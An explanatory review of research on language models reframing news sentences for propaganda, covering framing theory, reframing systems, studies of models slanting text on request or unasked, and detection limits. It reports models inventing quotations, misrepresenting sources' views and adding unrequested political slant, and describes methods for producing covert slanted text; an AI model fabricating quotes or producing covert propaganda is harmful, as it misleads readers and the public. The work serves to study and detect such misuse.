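# Automated reframing of news sentences for propaganda: the risks and what detection research shows

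## What it means to reframe a news sentence

Reframing a news sentence means rewriting it to emphasise a different aspect of the same event. The aspect a text emphasises is its frame. A sentence about a new law, for example, could emphasise the law's cost, its legality or its link to crime. Reporters, editors, press officers and campaigners have long done this by hand, but language models can now do it in seconds and in large quantities. Reframing matters to the study of propaganda because a reframed sentence can favour one side of a dispute without containing a false statement for a fact-checker to correct.

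### Truth, slant and propaganda

Slant is a consistent lean in wording, selection or emphasis towards one side of a dispute. It has to be consistent because one sharp verb may be an accident of style, while forty that favour the same side probably are not. Slant also varies independently of truth. If a city council raises the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20, a reporter who writes that it "squeezed another 20 cents out of riders" is telling the truth but taking the riders' side. Another reporter's statement that the fare went up to $2.50 would be neutral but wrong.

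Propaganda is communication designed to advance an actor's agenda by shaping beliefs, whether its claims are true or false. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) similarly defines it as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends, and notes that a propagandist can spread true information to redirect attention. One of its examples is an outlet that reports crime by white citizens as "crime" and crime by immigrants as "immigrant crime". Each headline may be accurate, but the bias is in the difference between them, so a reader who sees only one can't notice it.

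Disinformation is a narrower idea. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) gives a common definition of it as information that its makers know to be false or misleading. Misinformation also misleads, but without intent. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, added the term mal-information for genuine information spread to cause harm.

Scholars and officials have not agreed on these boundaries, and where they are drawn determines whether a true but slanted sentence falls under any of the terms. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) relies on a Joint Declaration on freedom of expression that reserves "disinformation" for statements that state actors know, or should know, to be false, and "propaganda" for statements that show "a reckless disregard for verifiable information". Under these definitions, a government that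 reframed the news carefully and accurately would produce neither. The wider definition of propaganda is therefore more useful for studying reframing, because the narrower one excludes sentences that are slanted but accurate.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of research on social networks, that a focus on false content overlooks manipulation that doesn't rely on falsehoods. The paper adds a test that does not depend on content, which it calls covertness. A covert influence campaign is an organised effort to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Readers can allow for the slant of an openly partisan column, but not when the same words come from an account that hides its sponsor. Concealment alone does not prove bad faith, and the paper gives the example of people under totalitarian regimes who must hide their identities.

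### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Researchers use "framing" for two different things, and the most famous experiment concerns the kind that news writers can seldom use. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked one group of 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose Program A, the certain option.

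A second group, of 155 people, faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die; under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C. A and C are the same program, since saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400, and B and D are the same gamble. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), so neither option is better in expected lives. Only the description differed, but most of the first group chose the certain outcome and most of the second chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to a tendency to avoid risks when thinking about gains and to accept them when thinking about losses.

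Equivalence framing states logically identical information in two ways, such as "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die". The finding that wording changes people's responses has held up, though the effect is smaller than first reported. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) cites a replication by 36 research teams that put the effect at 53 to 67 percent of the original. Gaines's own version, a 2020 survey of 1,000 Americans about coronavirus rules, found a gap of only about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from the pandemic did find the effect.

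The psychologist David Mandel raised a subtler objection, which the research blog Data Colada took seriously enough to test. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two descriptions are then no longer equivalent, and it is sensible to prefer A to C. Describing each option completely, with the good and bad outcomes side by side, avoids this problem. If at least 200 live and at least 400 die, all 600 are accounted for. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found a framing effect even among people who read complete descriptions, but only 97 participants did so. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the result with 477. Mismatched descriptions therefore explain only part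 of the effect.

News rarely comes in such neat pairs. Reporters mostly do emphasis framing, which means choosing which true considerations about an event to put forward. The standard account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), describes framing as selection and salience. A writer selects certain aspects of a situation and makes them more salient in the text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or credit, or what somebody should do about it. A single sentence may do several of these things, and many sentences do none. *News framing* (de Vreese, 2005) defines a frame more briefly as an emphasis in the salience of different aspects of a topic.

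*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses smoking to illustrate the contrast. A health agency can tell smokers that quitting will lengthen their lives or that carrying on will shorten them, and both messages give the same information. It can also warn that smoking endangers the smoker or that second-hand smoke endangers the smoker's family, and these warnings are both true but concern different people.

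Some scholars would keep the word "framing" for equivalence alone. The restriction is attractive because, if two texts carry identical information, any difference in how people respond must come from the wording, whereas a writer who presents different facts may be changing minds with those facts. But de Vreese argues that most political issues do not reduce to two identical scenarios. A report on oil drilling might stress petrol prices, unemployment, the environment or dependence on foreign energy, and none of these restates another. Kunjar and colleagues likewise conclude that strictly equivalent wordings cover too little of what journalists do. The broader sense is hard to avoid for news sentences, but under it nobody can draw a sharp line between framing readers differently and informing them differently.

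### From an idea to a label

Researchers need a fixed list of frames to count them, or to train a program to recognise or write them. Frames invented for one issue often do not apply to others; the "innocence" frame in the death penalty debate has no use in an argument about smoking bans. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents the Policy Frames Codebook, a list of fourteen general categories plus "other", meant to fit any policy issue. The categories include economics, morality, fairness and equality, crime, security, health, cultural identity, public opinion and politics. Narrower frames fall within these categories; "innocence", for example, is a case of fairness.

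The team brainstormed a draft list of frames, tested it on random samples of newspaper stories, television reports, blog posts and tweets, and revised it after each round. One check was how often coders had to use "other". In news coverage of immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, they chose it as the main frame for at most 1.5 percent of stories. This is good evidence that the list is broad enough, but weaker evidence that two people will apply it the same way.

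For *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues had university students read several thousand articles from 13 US newspapers on three issues. The students highlighted each stretch of text that suggested a frame, named the frame, and picked one main frame for the whole article. Agreement on the highlighted passages was low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, it ran from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. The measure is harsh because it penalises two readers who see the same frame but start and stop highlighting at different words, and the students had little guidance on where to start and stop. But some of the disagreement was about the frames themselves. Two annotators of one *Denver Post* editorial marked exactly the same passages as economic, but one read the opening paragraph as a policy proposal and the other as a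 matter of public opinion. Card and colleagues regard many such differences as valid interpretations and preserve them in the data.

The corpus labels passages and articles, not sentences. Chen, Stein and colleagues (2021) built an early system for rewriting sentences in a chosen frame, described in *Controlled Neural Sentence-Level Reframing of News Articles*. They converted the labels with a simple rule: a sentence has a frame if an annotator highlighted any part of it for that frame. A long sentence can therefore count as "economic" because of three words. They also merged the policy and political categories, which they found hard to tell apart. The resulting sentence labels usefully summarize how some readers saw a text, but they are imprecise, and any program that learns from them will be imprecise in the same way.

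### One fare rise, four sentences

The fare rise is a convenient test if we add a few more invented facts. The council voted 6 to 5 on a Tuesday, four months before local elections. Every rider pays the same single fare, whatever their income. A commuter who takes the bus both ways five days a week buys ten single tickets.

| Version | Sentence | What becomes prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The city council voted on Tuesday to raise the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | The decision |
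| Economic | A five-day bus commute will cost $2 more a week after the city council raised the single fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | The cost to a household |
| Fairness | The lowest-paid riders will pay the same extra 20 cents as the highest-paid after the city council raised the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | How the burden falls on rich and poor |
| Political | Four months before local elections, a city council split 6 to 5 raised the single bus fare from $2.00 to $2.20. | The contest for votes |

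All four sentences are true and give both fares. The labels follow the codebook, in which economic frames concern costs and benefits, fairness frames concern how evenly rules are applied and resources distributed among people, and political frames cover elections and partisan manoeuvring. The sentences differ in which supporting fact the writer chose from the shared set and where the writer put it.

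Sentences with the same frame can take different sides. "The bus service will earn 20 cents more on every single ticket after the council raised the fare" uses an economic frame, like the version about commuters, but is more favorable to the council. Boydstun and colleagues therefore code tone separately from frame. When they code immigration coverage, a story has a positive tone if advocates for immigrants would be pleased to see it, whichever frame it uses. The fare example also allows equivalence framing on a small scale, since a writer can call the same increase "20 cents" or "10 percent", and the second may well sound larger.

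### Hard cases

A loaded synonym can reframe a sentence. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reporter who may use "undocumented worker" or "illegal aliens" for the same people. The first phrase draws attention to jobs and the economy and the second to crime and deportation, so swapping them changes the frame. Changing "raised the fare" to "hiked the fare" adds disapproval but leaves price as prominent as before, so it slants the sentence without reframing it.

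Omission is a harder case. Suppose that in the same vote the council froze the price of a weekly pass, which most commuters use. The economic sentence in the table remains correct for anyone who buys ten single tickets, but many readers will wrongly conclude that commuting by bus has become more expensive for most people. Entman holds that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. On that view, omission is part of reframing, because a writer can't emphasize one aspect without playing down others.

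Whether a damaging omission is also disinformation depends on the definition. *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting fake news, quotes the European Union's Code of Practice as covering "false or misleading information" that somebody spreads for gain or to deceive and that may harm the public. A deliberate omission could qualify under that wording, but not under the Joint Declaration, which requires a false statement. Malkamäki and colleagues count selective claims as distorted content, but add that distorted content alone hardly ever proves a deliberate strategy, because careless handling of evidence is so common in mainstream debate. A practical test is whether the missing fact would reverse the conclusion that an ordinary reader draws. The frozen pass probably would, though people will disagree about many other facts.

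A writer can also reframe a news sentence with a detail that is true but untypical. A report might open with a cleaner who takes six buses a day between two jobs and will pay $6 more each week. If she exists, the sentence is accurate, even if hardly anybody else in the city travels like that. Journalists do this routinely. De Vreese lists such exemplars among the recognised framing devices, and cites research on US network television in the 1980s which found that coverage of poverty, crime and unemployment focused heavily on single events rather than their context. Opening with the cleaner is plainly reframing, but whether it deceives is disputed and depends largely on how the writer presents her case. A writer who leaves readers to assume that she is typical, instead of stating that "she is one of thousands", gives them no claim to check.

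An invented quotation is false even if it succeeds as reframing by bringing a new aspect of the story forward. Chen and colleagues report that their system generated a line in which John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, appeared as a New York Democrat and called something "a good idea". They saw no reason to think he had said it. Such a quotation also gives fact-checkers something definite to refute, which the other three cases may not.

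Ordinary editing raises the same questions in a milder form. An editor has to choose a headline, a first sentence, which sources to quote and how to end, and de Vreese lists all of these among the places where researchers look for frames. The neutral fare sentence left out the 6 to 5 vote, which made a contested decision look routine. Including the vote would have moved the sentence slightly towards the political version. Card and colleagues stress that even seemingly objective language frames its subject, and Entman observed that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still give readers one dominant interpretation, often one supplied by a skilful outsider. Reframing therefore cannot be an offence in itself. Propaganda differs from editing in its purpose, its consistent lean over many texts and, in the covert case, its hidden sponsor, and a single sentence seldom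 shows any of these.

### Machines, detectors and the argument for concern

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It predicts a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the passage is complete. Klincewicz and colleagues argue that generative AI changes the scale, scope and speed of propaganda, because a campaign can produce text cheaply, tailor it to many audiences and publish it faster than human writers could.

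Attempts to detect automated reframing rely mainly on two kinds of tool. An authorship detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A slant detector labels frames, bias or persuasion techniques in a text, regardless of who wrote it. Two numbers describe how well either tool works: the detection rate, which is the share of target texts it correctly flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other texts it wrongly flags.

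A tool's detection rate and false positive rate mean little unless we know both, as well as how rare the target is. Suppose a tool with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent checks 10,000 sentences, 100 of which come from a covert campaign. It would correctly flag 80 of those 100 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about six out of every seven flagged sentences would be false positives.

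The case for worrying about automated reframing rests on four premises:

1. Language models can reframe news sentences convincingly, keeping the facts and the natural flow of the text.
2. Reframed text moves readers.
3. Covert actors use language models in this way.
4. Neither readers nor tools reliably reveal it.

If all four premises hold, a hidden sponsor can shift opinion on a public question with sentences that are individually true, without anyone noticing. Each premise can fail independently. The first fails to the extent that models introduce errors such as the McCain quotation. On the second, Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because salience depends on what readers already believe. Only experiments on news readers can measure the effect. The third needs evidence of actual campaigns, not just of the capability to run them. The fourth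 is the easiest to misread. Almost every news sentence has a frame, so finding frames is not enough to reveal a campaign. A detection tool would have to show that a machine wrote the text, that the lean is systematic, or that someone is concealing their role in it.

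## How a language model changes the frame of a sentence

Reframing a sentence usually requires adding a fact. The economic version of the fare story relied on the number of tickets a commuter buys, and the political version on the date of the elections, neither of which is in the neutral sentence. A reporter finds such facts in notes or elsewhere in the article, and a program needs a source for them too. Early systems either added no facts, and so could change only the tone, or made facts up. Current models can draw on the whole article, but they don't always stick to what it says.

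### Changing the words

Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, built a program to turn a left-leaning headline into a right-leaning one about the same event, or the reverse. They collected 2,196 pairs of opposing headlines through AllSides, a website that rates US news outlets from left to right and groups their coverage by event. The program was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a text into a set of numbers and rebuilds a text from them. It could rebuild a headline in either a left-leaning or a right-leaning style, whatever the slant of the original.

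Other researchers had developed the method on restaurant reviews, where it could turn praise into complaint, but news was harder. In a collection of Yelp reviews, "excellent" was about 220 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so replacing a few words can reverse the verdict. In the political articles, words of praise and blame were about equally common on both sides. Names such as "Maduro" and "N.S.A." distinguished left from right better, because the two sides criticised and defended different people and institutions.

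A simple classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of whole articles as left or right, but only 76 percent of single sentences. After the team balanced the data to keep a few outlets from dominating, the figure for sentences fell to 59 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Longer texts give any classifier more evidence, but the lower accuracy on sentences also suggests that much of the slant lay in the choice and arrangement of material across an article, which rewriting one sentence can't reproduce.

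Three professional editors judged 200 of the program's headlines. They found 73 understandable and thought that 83 kept the event while reversing the lean, so at least ten of those 83 were headlines they did not find understandable. Lean is also hard to judge in such a short text. A similar panel saw opposite leans in only 58 of 100 pairs of headlines that real outlets had published.

One of the successes reversed the lean of a headline about the same event, but also made it false. The original headline reported that John McCain had urged Republicans not to block gun control, and the program's version was that he "has elected to avoid gun control". Chen and colleagues distinguish flipping a bias from changing a fact. They argue that the opposing side of a story often rests on different facts, which a program cannot supply if it has only the original text.

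Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan (2021) built a more cautious system in *ENTRUST*. It leaves most of the sentence alone and replaces a phrase with another that should refer to the same thing but have different connotations. Their stated aim, a benign one, was to make partisan or frightening arguments sound more trustworthy. They took about 300,000 sentences from a debating forum on Reddit and used a dictionary of emotional associations to find loaded words. A language model proposed substitutes that fitted the context, and they used the resulting sentence pairs to train a second model to make such replacements itself.

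To protect the meaning, the system produced several candidates for each sentence and kept the one that scored best on an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another. The full system replaced "soft power" with "diplomatic communication", but without the entailment step it used "military strength", which is close to the opposite. Paid raters scored how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the full system 3.30, the system without the entailment step 3.00, and two human experts 3.63.

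The check did not reliably catch changes in meaning. In a sentence about a US government memorandum, the system changed "targeted killing" to "extrajudicial execution". Both phrases can refer to the same deaths, but the second implies that they were unlawful, which the memorandum disputed. Chakrabarty and colleagues also acknowledge that the technology could have harmful uses. However, phrase replacement can't reframe a sentence in the fuller sense, because it can change "raised the fare" to "hiked the fare" but can't add a mention of the elections.

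### Filling in a missing sentence

To change the frame itself, Chen and colleagues moved in 2021 to rewriting whole sentences. They treated the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

1. Take three consecutive sentences from a news article and hide the middle one.
2. Train a language model to write a sentence that fits between the remaining two, using only examples in which the hidden sentence has a particular frame, such as the economic one.
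3. To reframe a new sentence, hide it in the same way and let the economic model fill the gap.

The team trained a separate copy of T5-base, a small general-purpose text model from Google, for each of four frames: economic, legality, crime, and a merged category for policy and politics. They used 53,547 training examples from the Media Frames Corpus, with 20,903 for policy and politics but only 6,605 for the economic frame.

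Chen and colleagues then tested three additions to the training. Two of them mainly help with coherence, meaning how well the new sentence fits its neighbours. Framed-language pretraining exposes the model to sentences from all four frames before it specialises in one, because a few thousand economic sentences provide little training data. Named-entity preservation gives the model the names of people, places and organisations from the hidden sentence, which helps it stay on topic.

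Adversarial learning is meant to strengthen the target frame. A model trained only on real passages learns to follow the surrounding text, so if the neighbouring sentences are about crime, it tends to write about crime even when the target frame is different. The team therefore added mismatched examples, which paired the neighbouring sentences from one passage with a sentence from elsewhere that had the target frame. The model learned to produce the frame whatever the context, but its sentences fitted the context less well.

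A small pilot showed the trade-off between framing and coherence. Two of the researchers rated eight combinations of these methods on 40 sentences rewritten in the economic frame, giving 0 for failure, 1 for partial success and 2 for success. Adversarial learning alone had the best framing score, 0.89, but scored only 0.50 for coherence. Pretraining with names scored 0.57 for framing and 1.35 for coherence. Names with adversarial learning came closest to balancing the two, with 0.88 for framing and 0.99 for coherence.

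For the main test, the team took 60 new sentences, rewrote each in all four frames, and paid five crowd workers to rate each rewrite on the same scale. The table gives the average ratings for rewrites that had to change the frame.

| Version of the system | Topic | Coherence | Framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and names | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Adversarial learning only | 1.58 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
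| Names and adversarial learning | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| Plain baseline, no additions | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| GPT-2 with pretraining | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.57 |

These scores look good but barely distinguish one system from another. The best version averaged 1.64 and the plain baseline 1.63. Even GPT-2, an older model given only the preceding sentence, reached 1.57. In the pilot, the researchers gave the baseline 0.49 for framing, while the crowd gave it 1.60. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the pilot used different sentences and a single target frame, but such a large gap suggests that the crowd was lenient. Chen and colleagues also wrote that perhaps the crowd workers "were not critical enough".

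The direction of the rewrite affected the scores more than the choice of system did. Sentences about crime were the hardest to move to another frame, with an average framing score of 1.52, compared with 1.61 to 1.64 for sentences from the other three frames. Rewrites from crime to legality had the lowest framing score, 1.48, and those from crime to economic had the lowest coherence score, 1.57. Chen and colleagues suggest that crime stories share less vocabulary with the others. Rewrites from legality to economic had the highest framing score, 1.75. Each direction was tested on only 15 sentences, so the exact ranking could easily change in a larger test.

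A more basic fault than the ratings is that the design never gave the model the full sentence it was supposed to reframe, so the model could not preserve what that sentence reported. Its input was only the two neighbouring sentences and, in some versions, a few names. In one example, the original reported that interracial marriage now had strong public support. The version trained for framing replaced this with a quotation from a tobacco industry spokesman who was also suing the tobacco companies. The false McCain quotation arose in the same way, since an invented remark by a senator plausibly fills a gap in a political story.

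The crowd workers answered six questions about each reframed sentence, covering coherence, topic and each of the four frames. They were not asked whether the new sentence was true or kept the old information, so a fluent fabrication could get full marks. Chen and colleagues did not consider the system ready for use, and recommended that anyone working with such technology label the reframed sentences.

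### Asking for a slant

A user can reframe an article by giving it to a model that follows instructions and describing the desired result in ordinary language. This requires no collection of labelled frames and no separate version of the model for each frame. The same model can rewrite a headline or an entire report in any of dozens of languages. The covert network known as CopyCop has already done this with real news. Because the model works from the original text, it can build a new frame from facts already in the article.

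Slant can enter a language model's output in two ways. The user may ask for it, as a propagandist would, in which case the important question is how reliably the model delivers it. The model may also add slant when the user wants only a summary, a headline or an article, which can affect any newsroom that uses these tools.

In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) gave nine language models journalists' summaries of 2,100 news articles. From each summary, each model wrote a left-wing article, a right-wing article and one with no stated slant, for a total of 56,700 articles. Four of the models were base models, which have learned only to continue a text, and the other five had further training in following instructions. Comparing the two groups shows how much the results depend on that training.

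To measure slant, they took the estimated probability that an article was right-wing and subtracted the probability that it was left-wing. They then compared the model's article with the human one:

shift = (model's right − model's left) − (human's right − human's left)

Suppose a classifier gives a human article a 50 percent chance of being right-wing and a 30 percent chance of being left-wing, and gives the model's version 30 and 40 percent. Subtracting the left-wing probability from the right-wing one gives scores of 0.2 and −0.1, so the shift is −0.3, a move to the left. Measuring the difference cancels some of the classifier's bias, because the same classifier scores both articles.

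Base models did not respond consistently to requests for a left-wing or right-wing article. Four of the five instruction-trained models did, and their articles were further left when the request was for a left-wing article than when it was for a right-wing one. The fifth, Gemma Instruct, stayed near neutral whatever the request. Requests for a right-wing article mostly produced centrist text, and only Llama 2-Chat clearly leaned right. These models are now old, but the contrast between base and instruction-trained models explains why reframing no longer needs a specially trained system.

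Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, repeated the exercise with nine newer models and also tested whether the models could recognise slant in existing news. They gave the models 12,000 articles, split equally among those that AllSides labels left, centre and right. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label 48.0 percent of the time and GPT-5 matched it 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Most models chose "centre" far too often.

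The models were much better at producing slant on request. For a separate set of 1,000 articles, each model wrote short summaries with a left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist slant, and one meant to be faithful to the original. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. The table shows how often the label matched the request for the five commercial models.

| Model | Left-leaning summaries | Right-leaning summaries |
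|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Among four smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, Ministral 3 succeeded 72 percent of the time when asked for left-leaning summaries, but none of the four exceeded 17 percent for right-leaning ones. When a summary missed its target, the judge usually rated it centrist and seldom placed it on the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that safety training pushes models towards cautious, moderate language, but they did not test this.

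All of these figures come from a single judge, Gemini, which was also one of the models under test. In the classification test, its F1 score on real news (a measure of accuracy averaged over the three labels) was only 0.433 out of 1, and like the other models it tended to answer "centre". Some of the failures in the table may therefore be slanted summaries that were too subtle for Gemini to detect. Because Gemini recognised 95 percent of Grok's left-leaning summaries despite its poor results on real articles, their slant is probably more blatant than that of ordinary news, as Kennedy and colleagues conclude. Propaganda meant to pass for reporting would need to be subtler, and the experiment did not measure how well models write such text or check whether the slanted summaries were still accurate.

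### Slant that nobody requested

Models can also slant an article when the user has named no side. In their 2024 experiment, Trhlik and Stenetorp found that in such cases most instruction-trained models wrote articles that were to the left of the human originals, with the strongest shift in GPT-4.

In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) ran a more controlled test of seven models, including GPT-4o. For each of 31 political topics, they had the models write news articles from ten invented interview statements, with the balance of left-wing and right-wing opinion set from one against nine to nine against one. Even when opinion was evenly split, only about 11 percent of the articles were neutral. The share ranged from 6.5 percent for a compact version of DeepSeek-R1 to 23.9 percent for Mixtral. Most models favoured the left, but 47 percent of GPT-4o's articles across all the settings leaned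 right.

Yoo and Shin told the models that they had no duty to be neutral and could take any position, so the result is a poor guide to how often an ordinary request for a news report would produce a slanted one. It does show that the models usually took a side when they were free to, and that the side varied from model to model.

A language model has less room to invent when it writes a headline. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, had five models write headlines for 14 articles about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The prompts varied, and some asked for an unbiased headline. Compared with the outlet's own headline, the models significantly strengthened the partisan lean in 3.0 percent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash strengthened it most often, at 5.8 percent,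 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least often, at 0.5 percent.

A less obvious change was in emphasis. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines had, and 18.5 percent of their headlines left the false claim uncorrected. One example was "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets". That headline is accurate, since Trump did repeat the claim, but someone who reads only the headline could easily believe the claim. The percentage overstates the danger somewhat, because Raman and colleagues also counted headlines that only alluded to the controversy. The study also can't establish a general rate, because it used only fourteen articles, all about one unusually notorious falsehood.

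Summaries show larger changes, at least in tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters CNN and NPR. Another model labelled each interview and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from the interview's in 21.9 to 26.2 percent of cases. Alessa and colleagues call this a change of framing, but they measured sentiment. Most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions, and almost none were from positive to negative. Some may reflect inconsistent labelling, since a long interview with mixed feelings is harder to label than a short summary.

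A drift towards neutral language can favour one side. For *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025), six people rated 11 news articles alongside versions that GPT-4o had edited or written afresh. GPT-4o tended to moderate strong views, whether hostile or sympathetic. With so few articles and raters, most of the individual shifts could be due to chance. But it is reasonable to worry that making a hostile article sound calm while leaving its claims in place may make it more persuasive.

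The studies used different measures, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Still, the models stayed closest to the original slant when they wrote headlines for a finished article. They were least balanced when they wrote a whole story from loose opinions, because they had more to decide and so more opportunities to introduce a slant.

### Whether the facts survive

A reframed text can have the slant its author wanted and still get the facts wrong, so researchers have to measure the frame and the facts separately. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) argue in *Frame In, Frame Out* that existing evaluations of machine-written summaries largely overlook framing, and they offer a large collection of news summaries for measuring it.

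The simplest factual check on a rewrite is to count the names it keeps. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined 50 entertainment articles that had been rewritten in the style of harder news. The average length fell from 231 words to 139, and only about half of the named people, places and organisations remained. Omitting a name does not make a text false, and many names in celebrity stories are incidental, but a rewrite that drops half of them also drops much of what the article reported.

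An entailment check, like the one in ENTRUST, compares meaning instead of names. It works reasonably well for replaced phrases but poorly for changes of emphasis, as the bus fare example shows. The neutral sentence does not entail that a commute "will cost $2 more a week", because it leaves out the number of tickets, so a strict check would reject an accurate rewrite with an economic frame. The same check would accept a sentence that reported the increase but left out the frozen weekly pass, since everything in it follows from the source. Comparing the rewrite with the full article prevents the mistaken rejection but does not catch the omission.

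A human reader can catch both kinds of error, but slowly. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), one expert compared 30 articles with versions in which a model had altered the sentiment, and marked any pair in which a fact had changed. The paper reports reasonably high factual consistency. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one reader and ten articles for each type of change.

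*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) offers the best evidence that a model can change how a whole article presents its facts without changing the facts themselves. Liu reduced each of 60 news articles to a list of six to ten basic facts. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 then produced nine versions of each article, 540 in all, by changing one of three things: the evaluative wording, the grammatical prominence of whoever acted, or the order of the information. Liu did not allow it to add or remove facts, alter names or numbers, or introduce new causes. All 540 versions passed checks for factual accuracy and professional plausibility. They had already gone through a validation procedure, so the perfect score shows that such reframing is possible but not how often a first draft would succeed.

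Liu next asked three other recent models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, to identify the framing and write a more neutral version without seeing the original. All three scored about 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well they preserved the facts. The score depends on matching words and numbers, so a correct paraphrase can lose points, and 0.84 does not mean that 16 percent of the facts were wrong. The models left most of the framing in place, undoing only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the recorded edits. They reversed only 75 of the 1,052 edits for which they had correctly identified both the type of framing and its direction.

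Changes to the order of information were the hardest to undo. This partly reflects a limit of the test, since a neutral article can order its facts in many ways and the models had no access to Liu's original order. A low score therefore shows that the edits survived, not necessarily that readers would still find every rewrite slanted. But it is evidence against the idea that an editor can remove a hidden slant just by running the text through a second model.

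Quotations are a harsher test, because a rewrite can clearly misstate a speaker's position. Yoo and Shin instructed their models to quote the interview statements without distorting them, but 33 to 38 percent of the quotations, depending on the model, made a speaker from one political side appear to hold the other side's views. Every model did this more often with openly partisan statements than with indirect ones, so ambiguity in the originals is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-4o, one of the seven models tested, scored the quotations. Two human evaluators agreed with its scores almost perfectly on a sample of 150 articles, though all of these were about immigration and came from a single model.

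Liu's reframed articles kept their facts, while Yoo and Shin's models misrepresented a third of their sources. GLM-5.2 is a much newer model, which may partly explain the difference. Rearranging a finished article is also easier than composing one from ten conflicting statements. In addition, Liu checked every version against a list of facts, whereas Yoo and Shin relied on an instruction. Reframing news in bulk without such checks is likely to produce some false output.

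## Whether reframed news changes what readers think

The case for concern assumes that reframed text affects readers. It could affect whether they click on a story, judge it fair, trust it, accept its claims, change their minds about a policy, or act on it, but one of these effects does not guarantee the next. Someone can click on the economic version of the bus fare story out of annoyance, or trust every word of it and still think the increase was necessary. Researchers who test machine-rewritten news have mostly measured clicks, perceived bias and trust, which are easy to record in an online survey. They have seldom measured belief and have hardly studied opinions about policy, which are often what a propagandist wants to change.

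### Milder words and changed frames

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether a language model could make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives. They ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They used ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the liberal US broadcaster MSNBC. A pilot group of conservatives had trusted these ten least out of twenty. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them, and each participant read some original headlines and some rewritten ones, but never both versions of the same headline.

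In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on a law became a "criticism" of it. The 176 Republican participants rated each headline from 1 to 7. Milder wording raised trust by 0.05 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17, so the data fit anything from a slight loss to a small gain. Milder wording also made no detectable difference to how biased or complete the headlines seemed, or to how willing readers were to consider the headlines' point of view.

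A separate group of 100 conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, did rate the milder ones as less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). People can evidently see the difference when they compare the two texts, but news readers normally see only one.

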